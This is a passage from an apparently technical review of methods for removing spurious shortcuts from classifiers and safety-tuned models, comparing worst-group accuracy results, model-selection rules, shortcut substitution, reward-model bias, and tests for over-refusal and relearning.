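| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 42.2% | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% | 60.1% |
| Resampling to balance labels | 70.0% | 74.1% | 61.0% | 66.8% | 64.3% |
| DFR with balanced labels | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 66.2% |

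Without group labels for tuning, JTT's lead over standard training almost vanishes. On CelebA, JTT was 34 points ahead in the original JTT paper, which used group labels for tuning, but it is nine points behind here. The missing labels can't explain the whole reversal, because standard training also scored ten points higher here than in that paper.

DFR has the highest mean, but nearly half of its lead over standard training comes from CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset. DFR raised worst-group accuracy there from 41.7% to 75.8%, but simple resampling reached 74.3%, so most of that gain probably comes from correcting for rare labels. On MultiNLI, DFR did slightly worse than standard training.

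These results provide little evidence about cues in text. Yang and colleagues classify MultiNLI as a dataset where some attributes are rare and CivilComments as one where some attributes and labels are rare, but neither as mainly a case of spurious correlation. Balancing the last layer helped on datasets with spurious correlations or rare labels, but not on those where attributes were merely rare or where the test data contained groups missing from training.

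Delzer and Bender tested a harder case, with very few counterexamples. Most of their image datasets had 1,000 images, with only eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. They gave DFR the correct group labels and refitted the last layer on 32 images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 7.3% to 34.1% on one dataset but only from 1.8% to 4.8% on another, and it fell from 38.2% to 35.8% on a third. On a dataset of ovarian follicles with at least 93 training images in every group, worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%.

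They tested DFR under unfavourable conditions, reusing training images to refit the layer and starting the networks from random weights. The more general problem was model selection. With two validation images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is far too coarse to choose between settings.

The most consistent method in that study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters each image until the classifier changes its decision, then uses a teacher to check whether the true class has also changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. On one task, worst-group accuracy rose from 1.0% to 84.4%. This supports creating counterexamples when they are scarce, but the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which gave the method information that DFR didn't have. Bender also helped develop the method.

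### Selecting a model without group labels

Yang and colleagues also compared rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with stopping at the best point for the worst group.

| Selection rule | Mean of six datasets | CheXpert | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Highest class-balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
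| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

Choosing by worst-class accuracy requires only ordinary labels and did far better on average than choosing by overall accuracy. The difference was largest on datasets with rare labels. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs where spurious correlation is the only problem the researchers identified, the two rules did almost equally well. But MetaShift is a weak test because standard training already reaches 82.1% accuracy on its worst group.

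Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy can fail. In the invented example with 1,000 requests, the labels are balanced, but worst-class accuracy is higher for the model that relies more on the cue. A developer of a safety-tuned model should therefore collect a small validation set with known cues and use worst-class accuracy only when that is impossible.

Published scores can depend on group labels even for methods that train without them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chose the best checkpoint of every method by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels to measure. Using the same criterion makes the comparison between methods fair, but a developer who has no group labels shouldn't expect the same scores.

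### When one shortcut replaces another

The standard benchmarks each have one known cue, but real data usually have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. A classifier must distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the label in 95% of training images, and both are misleading in only 0.25%.

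The table shows how many points accuracy drops between images with the training mix of cues and images where one or both cues mislead. In the last two rows, DFR had group labels for only one cue.

| Method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for one epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
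| JTT, first model trained for two epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| DFR, both cues labelled | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| DFR, background labelled | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR, object labelled | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

JTT reduced the drop for one cue but increased it for the other, and which cue improved depended on how long the first model trained. After one epoch, the first model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%, so its errors were mostly on images with misleading backgrounds. After two epochs, it relied about equally on both cues, so its errors included more images with misleading objects.

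DFR reduced both drops when the researchers labelled both cues, but when they labelled only one, it increased the drop for the other. Spectral decoupling increased neither drop, but it hardly changed reliance on the background. When Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer on ImageNet, spectral decoupling made almost no difference to reliance on three naturally occurring shortcuts.

Every method in the table still did better than standard training when both cues were misleading. Worst-group accuracy can therefore improve while accuracy on another group falls, so developers should report accuracy for every group.

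#### Why a group can get worse

Alavi explains this effect with a linear model in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the margin. If s is the strength of each feature, the margin is

$$m=s_{\text{intended}}+\sum_{\text{helpful cues}}s_j-\sum_{\text{misleading cues}}s_j$$

Randomising a cue during training removes its contribution to the model's margin. Suppose the content of a harmless request adds 2 to the margin for answering, an alarming word subtracts 3, and phrasing the request as a polite question adds 1.5. The total is 0.5, so the model answers. If the developer trains the model to ignore politeness, the total falls to −1 and the model refuses.

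The model has lost a second cue that happened to cancel the effect of the alarming word, but it relies on that word no more than before. For a blunt harmless request containing the same word, the margin improves from −2.5 to −1, although the model still refuses. In this linear model, removing a cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can cause new errors in other groups.

The bird photographs showed the same pattern. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose in both cases and reached 98.2% when the training covered both cues.

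#### Substitution in language models

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a related problem in reinforcement learning. Reward models often favour long answers, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R = R-\lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here R is the reward model's score, n is the number of tokens and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO, with λ values of 0, 4 and 8 and four random seeds for each value.

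The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. This doesn't prove that the model had switched to another bias in the reward model, because shorter answers leave less room for doubts and reasoning, which could also explain the change.

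Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set can't show whether a mitigation removed a bias, moved it to another feature or overcorrected. This is because a chat model trained against the changed reward writes different responses from those in the test set. They surveyed 30 published mitigations, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias. They recommend optimising responses against the changed reward, starting from at least two different chat models, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

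Sometimes a cue is too closely tied to useful information to remove on its own. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested an intervention meant to stop reward models from favouring answers that agree with a user's wrong suggestion. It used only questions the reward model got right without a suggestion. The intervention couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other trade-offs. A developer who refits a reward model's scoring head should therefore test answer pairs where the cue is helpful as well as pairs where it misleads.

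### Checking the repaired model

A test of a safety-tuned model should measure how often the model gives harmful answers and how often it refuses harmless requests, both with and without the cue. Otherwise, a model that just refuses more often could be mistaken for a repaired one. The test doesn't identify what the model now relies on, and its accuracy figures don't measure what share of refusals in ordinary use are justified.

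That last number depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a guard catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 95 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is only 16%. Yang and colleagues found on several datasets that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision for their worst class.

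Developers should also test cues that the repair didn't cover. Testing new alarming words shows whether the model has learned more than a list of words, while testing a different type of cue, such as formatting or language, can reveal whether it has replaced one shortcut with another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that passing such tests mainly shows that a model avoids known shortcuts, not that it uses meaningful features.

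Changing one cue at a time can miss shortcuts that duplicate each other. When Alavi gave a network eight redundant cues, changing one rarely altered the prediction because the other seven still supported it. Counting changed predictions found no cues in three of five runs, while measuring the change in the model's score found all eight. For a chat model, developers can measure the probability of a refusal as well as whether the model refuses. They can also change several suspected cues together.

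General capability tests can show that a repair has damaged other skills, but they need to include open-ended tasks. In the length-penalty experiment, accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU test didn't change while open-ended accuracy fell. Capability tests can also miss over-refusal, as they did in Yi and colleagues' experiments.

Repeating the whole procedure with several random seeds shows whether a gain is larger than the variation between runs. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the standard deviation over three seeds was 4.7 points for standard training on Waterbirds and 9.8 points for Learning from Failure on CheXpert, so a two-point gain from one run would mean little in either case. Running more seeds doesn't correct wrong labels or a test set that lacks the relevant cue.

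### Retraining as a check

A repaired model may still have most of what it needs to use the old shortcut. To check, a developer can briefly fine-tune a copy on data where the cue predicts the label again, measuring accuracy on counterexamples every few steps. Any model can learn a cue from such data, so the test needs a control. The same base model, trained from the start on balanced data, is suitable.

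Suppose both models begin at 85% accuracy on counterexamples. If the repaired model falls to 60% after 20 training steps and the control takes 200 to fall that far, the repair probably left much of the shortcut in place. If they fall at the same rate, the test found no sign of a hidden shortcut, but a different learning rate or dataset might reveal one.

A second version uses ordinary data in which the cue doesn't predict the label. This is closer to what happens when a customer fine-tunes a model for another task. The new data can't teach the model the shortcut, so if the model starts relying on the cue again, the repair is fragile.

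No published study appears to have used either test to compare the four methods. The closest evidence is Sheshadri and colleagues' relearning test for unlearned knowledge, but unlike unlearning, a shortcut repair can succeed even if the model still represents the cue.

After DFR, for example, refitting the last layer on the original data would quickly restore the shortcut. This doesn't mean the repaired classifier still relies on the cue, but anyone who trains it further should repeat the group tests afterwards.
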